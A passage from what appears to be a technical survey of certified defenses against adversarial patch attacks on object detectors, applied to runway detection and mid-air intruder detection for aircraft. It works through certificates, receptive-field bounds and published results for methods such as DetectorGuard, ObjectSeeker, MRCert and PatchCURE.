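An intruder is somewhere in between. Suppose the detector boxes only the left half of the example intruder at 300 m. The centre of the box is about 20 pixels from the centre of the aircraft, an error of half a degree or 3 m, which hardly affects the choice of manoeuvre. The error in distance is more serious if the system estimates distance from the width of the box, because a box half as wide makes the intruder seem twice as far away, at 600 m. At a closing speed of 130 m/s, the system would expect 4.6 seconds until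 the collision when only 2.3 remain. A partial box is therefore enough only if the system starts a manoeuvre as soon as it detects an intruder, or if it measures distance in some other way.

Boxes that are too large cause the opposite error. A box as wide as the frame would make an aircraft with an 11 m wingspan appear less than 10 m away and give no direction. Tiling reduces this problem, because a box around a whole 256-pixel tile still places the intruder within an area about 7 degrees wide. At 300 m, the centre of such a box is at most 18 m off horizontally and 18 m off vertically. That is accurate enough to tell a pilot where to look, but it may not show whether the intruder is above or below. A useful certificate for an intruder would probably combine a modest IoA with an upper limit on box size.

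### Where the patch can be

ObjectSeeker's evaluation divides patch positions into three sets. An over-patch has at least one pixel inside the object's box, a far-patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's height and width, and a close-patch is anything in between. DetectorGuard's evaluation uses the same names, but there an over-patch must lie completely over the object, and the other distances are measured on the network's internal grid. Results under the same name are therefore not directly comparable between the two papers.

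For the example camera, 10% of the full frame is 245 pixels. At 1 nautical mile, this is 214 m at the runway threshold, so many patches on the airfield would not count as far-patches. In the example crop, the limit is 26 pixels, or 22 m. At 0.3 nautical miles, only 42 pixels remain between the runway and each side of the crop, so a 26-pixel far-patch does not fit beside the runway.

If the attacker can choose any patch position, an object counts as certified only if the defense is guaranteed to protect it at every position, including the hardest. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall across all positions was identical to certified recall for over-patches, which overlap the object. In their test images, about 10% of VOC objects and 47% of COCO objects were smaller than the 1% patch, so the patch could cover them.

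This strictness can be excessive for a patch on the ground, because an attacker may be able to reach only a few places near an airport. A certificate could instead use a set of positions in metres, such as all the ground outside the perimeter fence. The strictness is more realistic for paint on an intruder, which is always an over-patch. It also suits a sticker on the window. An intruder on a collision course and the runway's aiming point on a steady approach both move little in the image, so the sticker can keep covering either one.

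### Phantom runways and shifted boxes

A hiding certificate guarantees that the output contains a box on the real object, but it doesn't limit what else the output contains. ObjectSeeker keeps all the boxes from the unmasked image and adds those that remain from the masked images, so a phantom box in any of these images can reach the output.

A landing system has to choose one runway. If it chooses the box with the highest confidence, it will pick a phantom at 0.99 over the real runway at 0.90. The certificate is still correct, but the system guides the aircraft to the wrong place.

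The system could instead raise an alert whenever the detector reports more than one runway. If only one real runway is in view and the certificate holds, the system either raises an alert or uses a single box that overlaps the real runway, so a separate phantom can't mislead it. An attacker could still cause alerts at will. At T = 0, the single box could also lie almost entirely on a parallel taxiway and overlap the runway by one pixel, so this approach also needs a high T and a limit on the box's size.

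An intruder detector can't use the same rule, because the number of aircraft in view is unknown. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking every box with a second classifier that is robust to patches. If the patch fills most of a box, the classifier may still label the patch as an object. They accept this because a patch has no correct class, but the error could make an aircraft climb or descend needlessly. They call this extension a strong empirical defense and give no proof for it.

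### From test images to a live image

Even a correctly defined certificate applies only to labelled test images, because the proof needs the object's true box. If certified recall in testing was 50%, the defense provably protected half of the test objects, but the crew can't tell whether it protects detection of the runway ahead. For live images, the 50% is a statistical estimate, and it is a good one only if they resemble the test images.

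*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that certifies live images, including images that already contain a patch. It works for image classification, where the output is one label for the whole image. The method assumes that every input is either a clean image or a clean image with one patch of limited size. The clean image can therefore differ from the input only inside one patch region, so an attacker could create it by patching the input. If the method proves that no patch within the size limit can change the input's label, the clean image must have the same label.

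Earlier masking defenses can't give this proof for a successfully attacked image. They require the unmasked image and every two-masked version of it to have the same label. But when a mask covers the patch, the original label returns, which differs from the unmasked image's label. MRCert instead searches for one mask after which adding any three more doesn't change the label. If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, MRCert certifies both that image and every patched version of it.

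Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 randomly chosen images with 16-by-16-pixel patches, which covered about 0.5% of each image. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35% of the images that had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE, an earlier masking defense, certified none of them. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, MRCert's share fell to 25%. Both methods were about 81% accurate on clean images, but MRCert certified only 58% of them against patches of the smaller size, compared with 64% for PatchCURE.

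These certificates guarantee only that the label matches the one the network would give the clean image. If that label is wrong, it can still be certified.

The method also has a problem with small objects. Suppose it labelled each sky tile "intruder" or "no intruder", with masks large enough to cover a 26-pixel patch. At 1,000 m, one mask can cover the example intruder completely, leaving only empty sky, and adding more masks doesn't change that. MRCert's rule would then give "no intruder" even on an unattacked image, because the method can't distinguish a small aircraft from a patch that looks like one. The idea seems more promising for the runway, which is larger than the patch in the example crop for most of the approach. However, the method would have to certify a box instead of a label, which Zhou and colleagues do not attempt.

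### The same patch in many frames

A camera takes many images of the same runway or intruder, and a patch in the scene or on the window usually appears in all of them. A proof for one frame remains valid when the patch repeats, because it covers every possible patch content. So if proofs hold for ten successive frames, the detector finds the object in all ten.

The danger is a long run of frames without a proof. Successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever prevents the proof in one frame will probably prevent it in the next. If frames were independent, a certified recall of 50% would give ten uncertified frames in a row a chance of only about 0.1%. The same 50% could mean that every encounter has a proof in half of its frames, or that half of all encounters have no proof at all. Test sets of separate photographs, such as VOC, can't show which is the case. For an intruder detector,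 reporting the longest gap between certified frames in each encounter would be more informative, since two aircraft closing at 130 m/s get 130 m closer during every second of the gap.

Xiang and Mittal leave video to future work, although they expect information from several frames to help. Like Xiang et al., they suggest running the defense on only some frames to save computing time, which would leave the frames in between without a certificate.

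A certified box in every frame doesn't guarantee a correct track. The detector could box the left half of the example intruder at 300 m in one frame and the right half in the next. Both boxes would have an IoA of 0.5, but the box's centre would move 39 pixels, or 5.5 m. At ten frames per second, a tracker that relied on these two boxes would calculate a sideways speed of 55 m/s for an aircraft flying straight towards the camera.

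## Tests and guarantees that are not patch certificates

Researchers have published guarantees for runway detectors and defenses for detectors on drones, some of which are described as "certified" or "provable". None covers every possible patch content at every allowed position. Some of the guarantees hold only for very small changes to the image, and others allow a fraction of cases to fail. Several of the defenses are supported only by test results.

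### Runway boxes under noise and changing light

The closest work to a certificate for runway detection is *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from the aircraft manufacturer Airbus and the French aerospace research centre ONERA. The paper calculates how inaccurate a slight disturbance of the whole image can make the detector's box around the runway.

The IBP IoU method has two steps. The first, bound propagation, converts a range for every pixel into a range for each of the predicted box's four coordinates. The second finds the lowest IoU that any box within these ranges can have with the true box. IoU rises as a coordinate approaches its true value, so the worst box has each coordinate at one end of its range. Checking the 16 such boxes gives the exact minimum. If the true box is 100 by 80 pixels and each predicted side can be off by up to 5 pixels,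 the IoU is lowest, at 0.79, when all four sides are 5 pixels too far inwards.

Cohen and colleagues tested a six-layer network on 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The aircraft was 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway in clear weather. The table shows the share of images for which they could prove an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Disturbance | Small | Medium | Large |
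|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (each pixel changes separately) | 97.2% at 0.0004 | 75.0% at 0.0006 | 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| Brightness (all pixels change by the same amount) | 94.4% at 0.004 | 86.1% at 0.006 | 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast (all pixels change in proportion) | 82.5% at 0.01 | 58.8% at 0.02 | 38.1% at 0.03 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A patch can change a pixel by the full range, which is 2,500 times as much. The network always outputs exactly one box, with no confidence score, so the proof doesn't cover missed runways or detections of runways that aren't there.

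The method can help find weak points. On one landing approach, a brightness change of 0.002 did little harm close to the runway but lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34 when the aircraft was far away. Cohen and colleagues also combined their results with an earlier verification of a network for the corner stage. All images passed the box stage with noise of 0.0002, but they all passed the corner stage only with noise up to 0.00000001. A proof for the box stage alone could therefore leave the more fragile stage without a guarantee.

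### Margins that work on average

Even on ordinary images, a detector's box often cuts off part of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues require the box to enclose the whole runway, so they use a calibration set of labelled images to measure how far each side of the detector's box falls short of the true side. They then move each side outwards by a margin large enough for 92.5% of the calibration boxes. Each side of the enlarged box falls short in at most 7.5% of cases, so at least one of the four does in at most 30%, and the box encloses the whole runway with a probability of at least 70%.

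On LARD test images, the enlarged boxes enclosed the runway in 74% to 77% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. When a box counted as correct only if it fully enclosed the runway and had a sufficient IoU, enlarging the boxes raised average precision from about 1% to 53–57%.

The 70% guarantee is valid only if future images resemble the calibration images. An attacker breaks this assumption by adding a patch that the calibration set does not contain. If the patch shifts the box by 100 pixels, a 12-pixel margin does not bring the runway back inside, and if the patch hides the runway, there is no box to enlarge. A stricter failure rate than 30% would produce larger boxes, but the guarantee would still depend on the same assumption. Zouzou and colleagues mention variants of the method that withstand adversarial changes but did not use one. Their results give a realistic idea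 of the margin a runway detector needs when there is no attacker.

### Median smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a certified defense that works with any existing object detector. The defense makes 2,000 copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation σ of 0.25. A second network removes most of the noise from each copy before the detector runs on it. For each box coordinate, the defense outputs the median of the 2,000 results.

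The proof limits the total size of the attacker's change, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to pixel values. If this is less than ε, the median for the attacked image must lie between two percentiles of the results for the clean image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues used ε = 0.36, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a box lies between columns 400 and 410 in the middle 85% of the noisy copies. No attack within the limit can then move the median outside those columns. The worst IoU again follows from checking 16 boxes. Because the percentiles are estimates from random samples, the bounds hold with a stated confidence of 99.999%.

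On 5,000 COCO images, the defense lowered YOLOv3's AP from 48.7% to about 32%. The certified AP, which is guaranteed under any attack within the limit, was 4.2%. An actual attack lowered recall by only 1.1%, so the detector is probably much more robust than has been proved. The defense also runs the detector 2,000 times per image, which rules out use in flight with current methods.

Patches change an image by far more than the limit of 0.36. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3 ≈ 1.73, almost five times the limit. An attacker who spread the permitted change evenly over a 26 by 26 pixel patch could alter each value by only 0.008, or two brightness steps out of 255. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues leave patches to future work and suggest derandomized smoothing as a starting point.

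### Defenses with test results only

Adversarial training adds correctly labeled attacked images to a network's training data. The 2024 paper on federated adversarial learning applies this to LARD. In federated learning, several participants train a shared network without exchanging their images, which could suit airlines or manufacturers that do not want to share flight recordings. The researchers tested the detector on attacked images but did not prove a bound, so the results apply only to those attacks.

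*Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) makes a stronger claim for Ad_YOLO+, a detector trained to recognise patches as a separate kind of object while still detecting whatever they cover. In simulations of a vehicle or drone tracking a target, a standard detector had an AP of 8.8% under attack, compared with 71.4% for Ad_YOLO+. The paper also reports 74.63% "robust provable accuracy" against square patches anywhere in the image.

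Gu and colleagues define provable accuracy as the share of test images for which a mathematical guarantee holds, but they describe no calculation that could provide one, such as a bound on the network's output or a check of every patch position. The 74.63% they report is a mean average precision, and they give the same figure for the COCO test set and for drone images with patches covering 30% of each target. Their reported gains of 2.28 points in provable accuracy and 2.61 points in clean accuracy are the differences between 74.63% and two other figures in a single table of average precision, 72.35% for an earlier version of the detector and 72.02% for an undefended one.

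The 74.63% therefore applies only to the tested images and is not a patch certificate. Gu and colleagues found that the detector failed to recognise patches generated from other image collections.

Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, make a more modest claim about a defense for drones that detect vehicles on the ground. They train a small network to fill in covered parts of an image, without showing it any adversarial patches. The defense reduced the attack's success rate by about 30% on average and added about 4% to the processing required.

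Their tests without the defense may be more relevant to certification. Adversarial patches covering 20% of each vehicle's box hid 84% of the vehicles that the detectors had found. Plain grey patches of the same size hid 53%. A certificate would have to cover plain grey patches, so none is possible for those vehicles with the same detectors. Better protection against adversarial patterns would not help, because the detectors cannot find these vehicles without the covered part. Pathak and colleagues left out objects smaller than 0.1% of the image, which would exclude the example runway at 1 nautical mile and the example intruder at 300 m.

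### Attackers who know the defense

A defense can look strong in tests if the attack doesn't take it into account. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, examined two defenses for image classifiers that try to find a patch and weaken or remove it. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do in patches. Digital Watermarking (DW) masks dense clusters of pixels that strongly influence the network's answer.

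The attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image. When they ignored the defense, a classifier with LGS still labelled 78% of images correctly with a 42 by 42 pixel patch. When they included the smoothing step in their calculation of the patch, accuracy fell to 14%. For DW, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. DW contains a step that normally prevents attackers from calculating how a pixel affects the answer, but Chiang, Ni and colleagues got around this by treating the step as if it left the image unchanged.

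These results are a good reason to want a proof, but a more recent comparison shows that a certified defense can give up detection performance to provide one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine uncertified and two certified defenses for detectors against T-SEA, an attack that hides people. The table gives the AP for people with one patch in the image, for two detectors and a selection of the defenses.

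| Defense | Certified | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 32.2% | 43.7% |
| NutNet | no | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| NAPGuard | no | 87.4% | 85.9% |
| PAD | no | 86.6% | 84.7% |
| LGS | no | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| ObjectSeeker | yes | 69.2% | 71.5% |
| DetectorGuard | yes | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| SAC | no | 61.9% | 67.4% |

With YOLOv3, seven of the nine uncertified defenses did better than ObjectSeeker, the best by 18 points. With Faster R-CNN, five did. An operator who expected only known attacks would have good reason to prefer one of these defenses.

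The comparison is much weaker evidence of how the defenses perform against attackers who adapt. LGS is ahead of both certified defenses in this table, even though Chiang, Ni and colleagues had broken it five years earlier. Zheng and colleagues also found LGS and SAC easy to bypass in a separate test with attackers who knew the defenses. A stronger attack may also lower a certified defense's AP, but it can't lower the certified recall as long as the patch stays within the stated set.

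PAD held up well in that test. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its complex segmentation model, which makes it difficult to calculate an effective patch. That is not very reassuring, since DW also seemed to have such an obstacle until attackers found a way around it. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, during which two aircraft closing at 130 m/s would get almost 4 km closer. In tests with printed patches, it often mistook people for patches and removed them, an error that could erase a real aircraft in an intruder detector.

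Uncertified defenses can also fail when the attacker hasn't adapted to them. SAC, which detects patches and blacks them out, had an AP of 4.2% against one type of patch absent from its training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a larger variety of patches, still excluding this type, its AP rose to 71.3%. More varied training clearly helps, but no amount of it shows which patches remain dangerous.

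### The first patch certificate

Chiang, Ni and colleagues also produced the first certified defense against patches, using bound propagation. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch can take any value from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its exact value. Suppose a feature is the sum of three pixels weighted by 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3. The first two are inside the patch. The third is outside and has a value of 0.6, so it contributes 0.18. The feature therefore lies between 0.18 − 0.8 = −0.62 and 0.18 + 0.5 = 0.68, whatever the patch shows.

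The ranges pass through all the layers to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label, no patch at that position can change the answer. The procedure repeats this for every position.

The method works only on very small images. On MNIST, which has handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, it certified 91.6% of images against 2 by 2 pixel patches and 62.0% against 5 by 5. On CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the best network certified 30.3% against 5 by 5 patches. That network labelled only 47.8% of clean images correctly, compared with about 66% for undefended networks. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did not expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

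They also checked other patch shapes, which matters because ground patches can look like thin strips from the air. On CIFAR-10, 29.0% of images were certified against 25-pixel straight lines, almost as many as against squares. On MNIST, the share fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. A certificate for squares is a poor guide to how well a network withstands a strip of the same area, so each shape needs its own check.

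In principle, this approach could give a patch certificate for runway boxes. Bound propagation would give a range for each box coordinate that holds for any patch content, and the second step of IBP IoU would turn those ranges into a guaranteed IoU. No one appears to have published this combination, or any other patch certificate for LARD, the Airborne Object Tracking dataset or similar flight images.

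Computing time would be a problem, because a 26-pixel patch has 231² = 53,361 possible positions in the example crop. The ranges would probably also be too wide. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, noise of 0.0004 gave each of the image's 196,608 colour values a range of 0.0008, and these ranges add up to 157. A 26-pixel patch gives 2,028 values a range of 1 each, a total about 13 times as large. By this rough measure, only a patch of about 7 by 7 pixels would match the noise that 97.2% of the images withstood. Even that may be optimistic, because bounds tend to loosen when a few features have very wide ranges. Covering the square metre of paint on the example intruder at 300 m already takes a 9 by 9 pixel square.

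## Small receptive fields

A detection network turns an image into a grid of features. Each feature is a list of numbers describing one area of the image, and its receptive field is the square of pixels it depends on. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this square is 483 pixels wide. The network usually works on images of about 224 by 224 pixels, so even a small patch lies in the receptive fields of most features.

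Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches that covered 3% of each image, and worked out which label each feature would give on its own. The patch raised the share of these labels that were wrong only from 60% to 84%, but the network's final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the attacked images. The network averages its features, so a few with extremely large values can decide the result.

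Defenses in this family shrink the receptive field and combine features in a way that a few extreme values can't dominate, instead of averaging them.

### How many features a patch reaches

Suppose each feature depends on r pixels along each axis, and the fields of neighbouring features start s pixels apart. The distance s is the stride. A patch p pixels wide can corrupt at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

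features per axis, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The formula comes from counting the fields that can overlap the patch. If the patch covers columns a to a + p − 1, a field that starts at column b overlaps it only when b is between a − r + 1 and a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 columns, and fields start only at every s-th column.

Several of these defenses use BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed in 2019 to make image classifiers easier to interpret. It is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace some of the 3 by 3 filters. Two successive 3 by 3 filters have a receptive field 5 pixels wide, and replacing one of them with a 1 by 1 filter reduces the width to 3. BagNet comes in versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

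In the version Xiang and Mittal use for DetectorGuard, r is 33 and s is 8. A 26-pixel patch reaches up to ⌈58/8⌉ = 8 features per axis, or 64 in total. A patch of a single pixel still reaches up to 5 per axis, or 25 in total.

### Combining the features

A small example shows how the proofs work. A classifier decides whether an image shows a runway or a road. It has one row of eight features, and a patch can corrupt any two neighbouring ones.

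| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for runway | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Evidence for road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

If the classifier simply adds up the evidence, an attacker can win by raising the road evidence of one feature to 100.

Clipping limits each value to a fixed range, here 0 to 5. At worst, the patch sets the runway evidence of two features to 0 and their road evidence to 5. If it covers features 3 and 4, the runway total is 15 and the road total is 13. The runway total is higher by at least 2 wherever the patch is, so the certificate holds. With an upper limit of 10, the certificate would fail. Clipped BagNet, one of the first defenses of this kind, combined BagNet with clipping in early 2020.

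In a majority vote, each feature counts as one vote for the class with more evidence. The runway wins 8 to 0, and a patch can change two votes, so the runway would still win 6 to 2. The survey by Xiang and colleagues gives the general condition that the winner's lead must be more than twice the number of votes the patch can change.

For each class, PatchGuard's robust masking removes the pair of neighbouring features with the most evidence for that class and adds up the rest. Suppose the road evidence outside the patch is t and the attacker creates an amount e inside it. The removed pair must contain at least e, because otherwise PatchGuard would have removed the patch's pair instead. The remaining evidence is therefore at most t, however large e is. In the example, the road can never score more than 5.

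The runway's score can fall because the patch sets two of the runway's features to zero and because the method then removes the strongest remaining pair. If the patch is on features 4 and 5, the score drops to 15, and removing features 2 and 3 lowers it to 8. No other patch position gives a lower score. Since 8 is more than 5, the certificate holds without any upper limit on the features' values.

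Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues tested robust masking on BagNet-17 with a patch covering 1% of the image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, robust masking classified 55.1% of clean images correctly and certified 32.3%, compared with 49.5% and 13.4% for Clipped BagNet. On a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished labels, robust masking classified 95.2% correctly and certified 89.0%. A detector that has to recognise only runways, or only aircraft, is closer to the ten-label task. However, objects in ImageNet photographs usually fill much more of the image than a runway or an intruder does.

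### DetectorGuard

A classifier gives one label for the whole image, but a detector must find objects at unknown positions. DetectorGuard solves this by running a robust classifier at many positions and using the results to check an ordinary detector. It works in four steps:

1. The base detector, an ordinary network such as YOLOv4, draws its boxes on the image.
2. BagNet-33 computes the features, and the defense moves a window of 8 by 8 features across the grid. At each position, it sets negative evidence to zero and adds up the evidence in the window for every object class and for "background".
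3. Each position on the grid collects the totals of all the windows that contain it. The defense keeps the highest total for any object class, discards the label, and marks the position if the total exceeds a threshold. The marks form the objectness map, which shows where an object seems to be.
4. The explainer compares the map with the boxes and erases all marks inside each box. If a dense cluster of marks remains, DetectorGuard raises an alert. Otherwise, it outputs the base detector's boxes unchanged.

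A cluster counts as dense only if at least one mark has 24 marks within three grid positions of it, so scattered errors on the map don't trigger an alert.

The map often misses objects, because BagNet is a weaker network than the base detector. These misses don't harm the output on clean images, because DetectorGuard keeps any box the base detector draws where the map has no marks. Only false marks cause harm there, by triggering false alerts, so Xiang and Mittal set the threshold high enough to make these rare. As a result, AP on clean images falls by less than one percentage point. However, an object missing from the map can't be certified, and keeping unmatched boxes also lets phantom boxes through.

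### The theorem

The certification procedure first checks that DetectorGuard finds the object on the clean image. Then, for each patch position in the stated set, it zeroes every feature the patch can affect. Clipping rules out negative evidence, so zero is the most harmful value an attacker can give a feature's evidence for the object's class. The procedure recomputes the objectness map from the remaining features and looks for a dense cluster in the object's area.

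By the theorem, if a cluster remains for every patch position, no hiding attack from the set can succeed, because DetectorGuard will either detect part of the object or raise an alert. The attacker may control the base detector completely, but the detector's boxes can prevent an alert only by covering marks in the object's area.

This overlap is weaker than it sounds, because the explainer measures it on the feature grid, where a box includes every feature whose receptive field overlaps any of its pixels. With 33-pixel fields, two boxes up to about 30 pixels apart in the image can share features. In the example camera, 30 pixels span about 4 m at an intruder 300 m away and 26 m at a runway threshold 1 nautical mile away. A box slightly to one side of an intruder can still alert a pilot to it, but a box beside the runway is useless for finding the runway's corners.

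Xiang and Mittal also tried PatchGuard's robust masking in place of clipping. Masking certifies more ImageNet photographs, but it did worse here. With a simulated base detector that made no mistakes on clean images, certified recall on VOC for patches placed over the object was 4.7% with masking and 8.3% with clipping. A hiding attack only needs to lower the evidence for the object. Clipping is guaranteed to keep the evidence outside the patch, while robust masking may also remove a strong group of features that the patch did not touch.

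### Certified recall on photographs

For the ObjectSeeker paper, Xiang and colleagues retested DetectorGuard with a newer base detector, YOLOR, and a square patch covering 1% of the image. The original tests by Xiang and Mittal used YOLOv4 and a 32-pixel patch, which covers 0.6% of a 416 by 416 pixel image. The table shows certified recall at a clean recall of 0.8, except for COCO, where clean recall is 0.6.

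| Dataset and test | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 1% patch | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, 32-pixel patch | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO, 1% patch | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, 32-pixel patch | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI, 32-pixel patch | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The two papers use different base detectors and define the three patch positions differently, so the higher figures for the larger patch do not mean that larger patches are easier to defend against.

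A better base detector would raise certified recall only slightly, because the main limit is the objectness map. With the simulated detector that makes no mistakes, certified recall in the original VOC test was 28.6% for far-patches and 8.3% for over-patches, hardly more than with YOLOv4.

A smaller patch also helps little. When Xiang and Mittal reduced the patch from 32 to 8 pixels, certified recall on VOC rose by 2.0 percentage points for close-patches and 2.8 for over-patches. The corrupted-feature bound may explain why. The smaller patch has one-sixteenth of the area, but the number of corrupted features falls only from 64 (8 per axis) to 25 (5 per axis). Certifying against a square metre of paint instead of a 1% patch would therefore help less than the difference in area suggests.

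Certified recall is much higher for larger objects. For dogs, which tend to fill a large part of a VOC photograph, it was about 60% against close-patches. 15% of all VOC objects and 45% of COCO objects were smaller than the 32-pixel patch.

DetectorGuard can also certify against two patches, because the procedure can set two groups of features to zero. In a small test on 50 VOC images with the simulated detector, adding a second 32-pixel patch lowered certified recall from 8.7% to 3.1% for over-patches but left it at 27.3% for far-patches. The far-patch result may matter near an airport, where an attacker could put up several panels but might not get any onto the runway.

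### The runway and the intruder

In the example crop at 1 nautical mile, the runway's box measures 52 by 80 pixels. The runway influences every feature whose field overlaps it, so the same formula gives ⌈84/8⌉ = 11 features across and ⌈112/8⌉ = 14 down, or 154 in total. The 26-pixel patch can corrupt 64 of these, about 42%, although it covers only 16% of the box. Dividing the box's width by the stride would undercount the runway's features, giving only 6 or 7 across and making a patch that reaches 8 look wider than the runway.

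Only 12 to 18 features have fields that lie entirely inside the runway's box. These are the most informative features, and a patch in the middle of the box reaches all of them. The 90 features that remain mix the runway with the ground around it. Even an 11-pixel patch reaches 6 features per axis, and in the middle of the box it misses at most one row of the most informative features.

A rough calculation, assuming that all 154 features carry equal evidence for a runway, gives a highest score on the worst-case map of at most about 41% of the clean map's highest score when a 26-pixel patch is in the middle of the box. For an 11-pixel patch, the limit is 58%. To withstand the larger patch, the clean image's score would therefore have to be about two and a half times the threshold, and probably more, because a certificate needs a whole cluster of marks. Only a test with a network trained on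 runways could show whether this is realistic.

The example intruder at 300 m measures 78 by 19 pixels and influences up to 14 by 7 features. A 26-pixel patch over it corrupts all 7 rows in 8 of the 14 columns, or 56 of 98 features. The square metre of paint on its nose, which fits in a 9-pixel square, can corrupt 36 features. No receptive field fits entirely inside the intruder's box, which is only 19 pixels high. This matters less against a clear sky than it does for a runway, because the rest of the field contains little that could cause an error.

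At 1,000 m, the same paint is about 2 pixels wide, but it may straddle 3 pixel columns and 3 pixel rows. It can then corrupt 25 of the 35 features that the intruder influences. Although the paint covers only 3.4% of the intruder's box, certifying a detection against it looks very difficult at that range.

### Making the field smaller

The table gives the largest share of an object's features that each patch can corrupt, calculated with the same stride of 8. BagNet's smaller versions would reduce these shares.

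| Receptive field | Runway at 1 nautical mile, 26-pixel patch | Runway at 1 nautical mile, 11-pixel patch | Intruder at 300 m, 26-pixel patch | Intruder at 300 m, 9-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 42% | 23% | 57% | 37% |
| 17 pixels | 33% | 15% | 50% | 27% |
| 9 pixels | 28% | 10% | 45% | 20% |

Enlarging the crop before it enters the network has a similar effect. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 192 pixels wide for BagNet. If the example crop were twice as wide and high, the runway would influence 17 by 24 features, and the patch would be 52 pixels wide and influence 11 by 11. The corrupted share would fall from 42% to 30%. But enlargement adds no detail, and each feature would then depend on a region about 16 original pixels wide instead of 33.

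A smaller receptive field gives each feature less context. At 1 nautical mile, 33 pixels span about 29 m at the threshold, so no single feature can cover both edges of the 45 m runway there. With 17 pixels, a feature covers about 15 m, in which a runway may look much like a taxiway or a road. Summing the features over a window does not supply the missing context, because the sum ignores how the features are arranged and would be the same if the two edges swapped places.

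This affects an intruder less at long range. At 1,000 m, the intruder is 23 pixels wide and fits inside a 33-pixel field but not inside a 17-pixel one. The smaller field therefore removes context at the same distance where the paint corrupts most of the features.

In their survey, Xiang and colleagues regard this conflict between robustness and clean performance as fundamental. They put the clean accuracy of defenses with small receptive fields at about 50% to 70% on ImageNet, compared with more than 80% for the best ordinary networks. They suggest that a proof that accounts for the patch's actual influence on each feature might narrow the gap. In practice, a feature depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field, so a patch that touches only the edge has little influence, but the present bound treats the feature as completely corrupted. The new proof could certify more objects with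 the same network, but the survey leaves this as an open question.

### Small fields first, large fields later

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restores some of the context by dividing the network in two. The early layers have small receptive fields, so a patch corrupts only a limited block of their features. The later layers have large receptive fields and can relate distant parts of the image. The defense masks different blocks of the early layers' features in turn and runs the later layers on each masked version.

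Where PatchCURE splits the network determines the balance between speed and accuracy. If almost all the layers come before the masking step, the defense runs about as fast as an undefended network, because it repeats only the last layers, which take little computation. If all the layers come after the masking step, PatchCURE becomes an ordinary defense that masks pixels. On ImageNet, the fast versions had clean and certified accuracy 16 to 23 percentage points higher than earlier defenses of similar speed.

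For the early layers, Xiang, Wu and colleagues used either BagNet or a modified vision transformer. A vision transformer divides the image into squares, here 16 by 16 pixels, and normally combines information from all of them in every layer. The modified version combines information only within small groups, such as 2 by 2 squares, so a patch affects only the groups it touches. In the example crop, a 26-pixel patch touches at most two of these 32-pixel groups along each axis, or four in total. The runway's box touches up to 12 groups (3 by 4), so the patch can corrupt four of them. In the worst case, those four form a block 64 pixels wide that covers the runway's full width but not its full length.

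For a runway, the later layers could then check whether two edges converge correctly, which adding up BagNet's features cannot do. But PatchCURE is an image classifier and does not draw boxes. Xiang and Mittal expect DetectorGuard to benefit from any better robust classifier, but DetectorGuard would need a guaranteed score for every window of the map. Each of its 8 by 8 windows spans 89 pixels, enough for the width of the runway at 1 nautical mile. At 0.3 nautical miles, the runway is 172 pixels wide, so the later layers would again receive only part of it unless the crop grew with the runway.

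## Derandomized smoothing

PatchCURE limits what a patch can reach by changing the network's early layers. Derandomized smoothing has a similar effect with an ordinary network, because it removes most of the image before the network runs. Levine and Feizi developed it for image classifiers in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). The defense keeps one narrow vertical band of the image and replaces all other pixels with a value that means "no data". A network trained on such bands classifies each band. The defense repeats this for every band position and outputs the label with the most votes.

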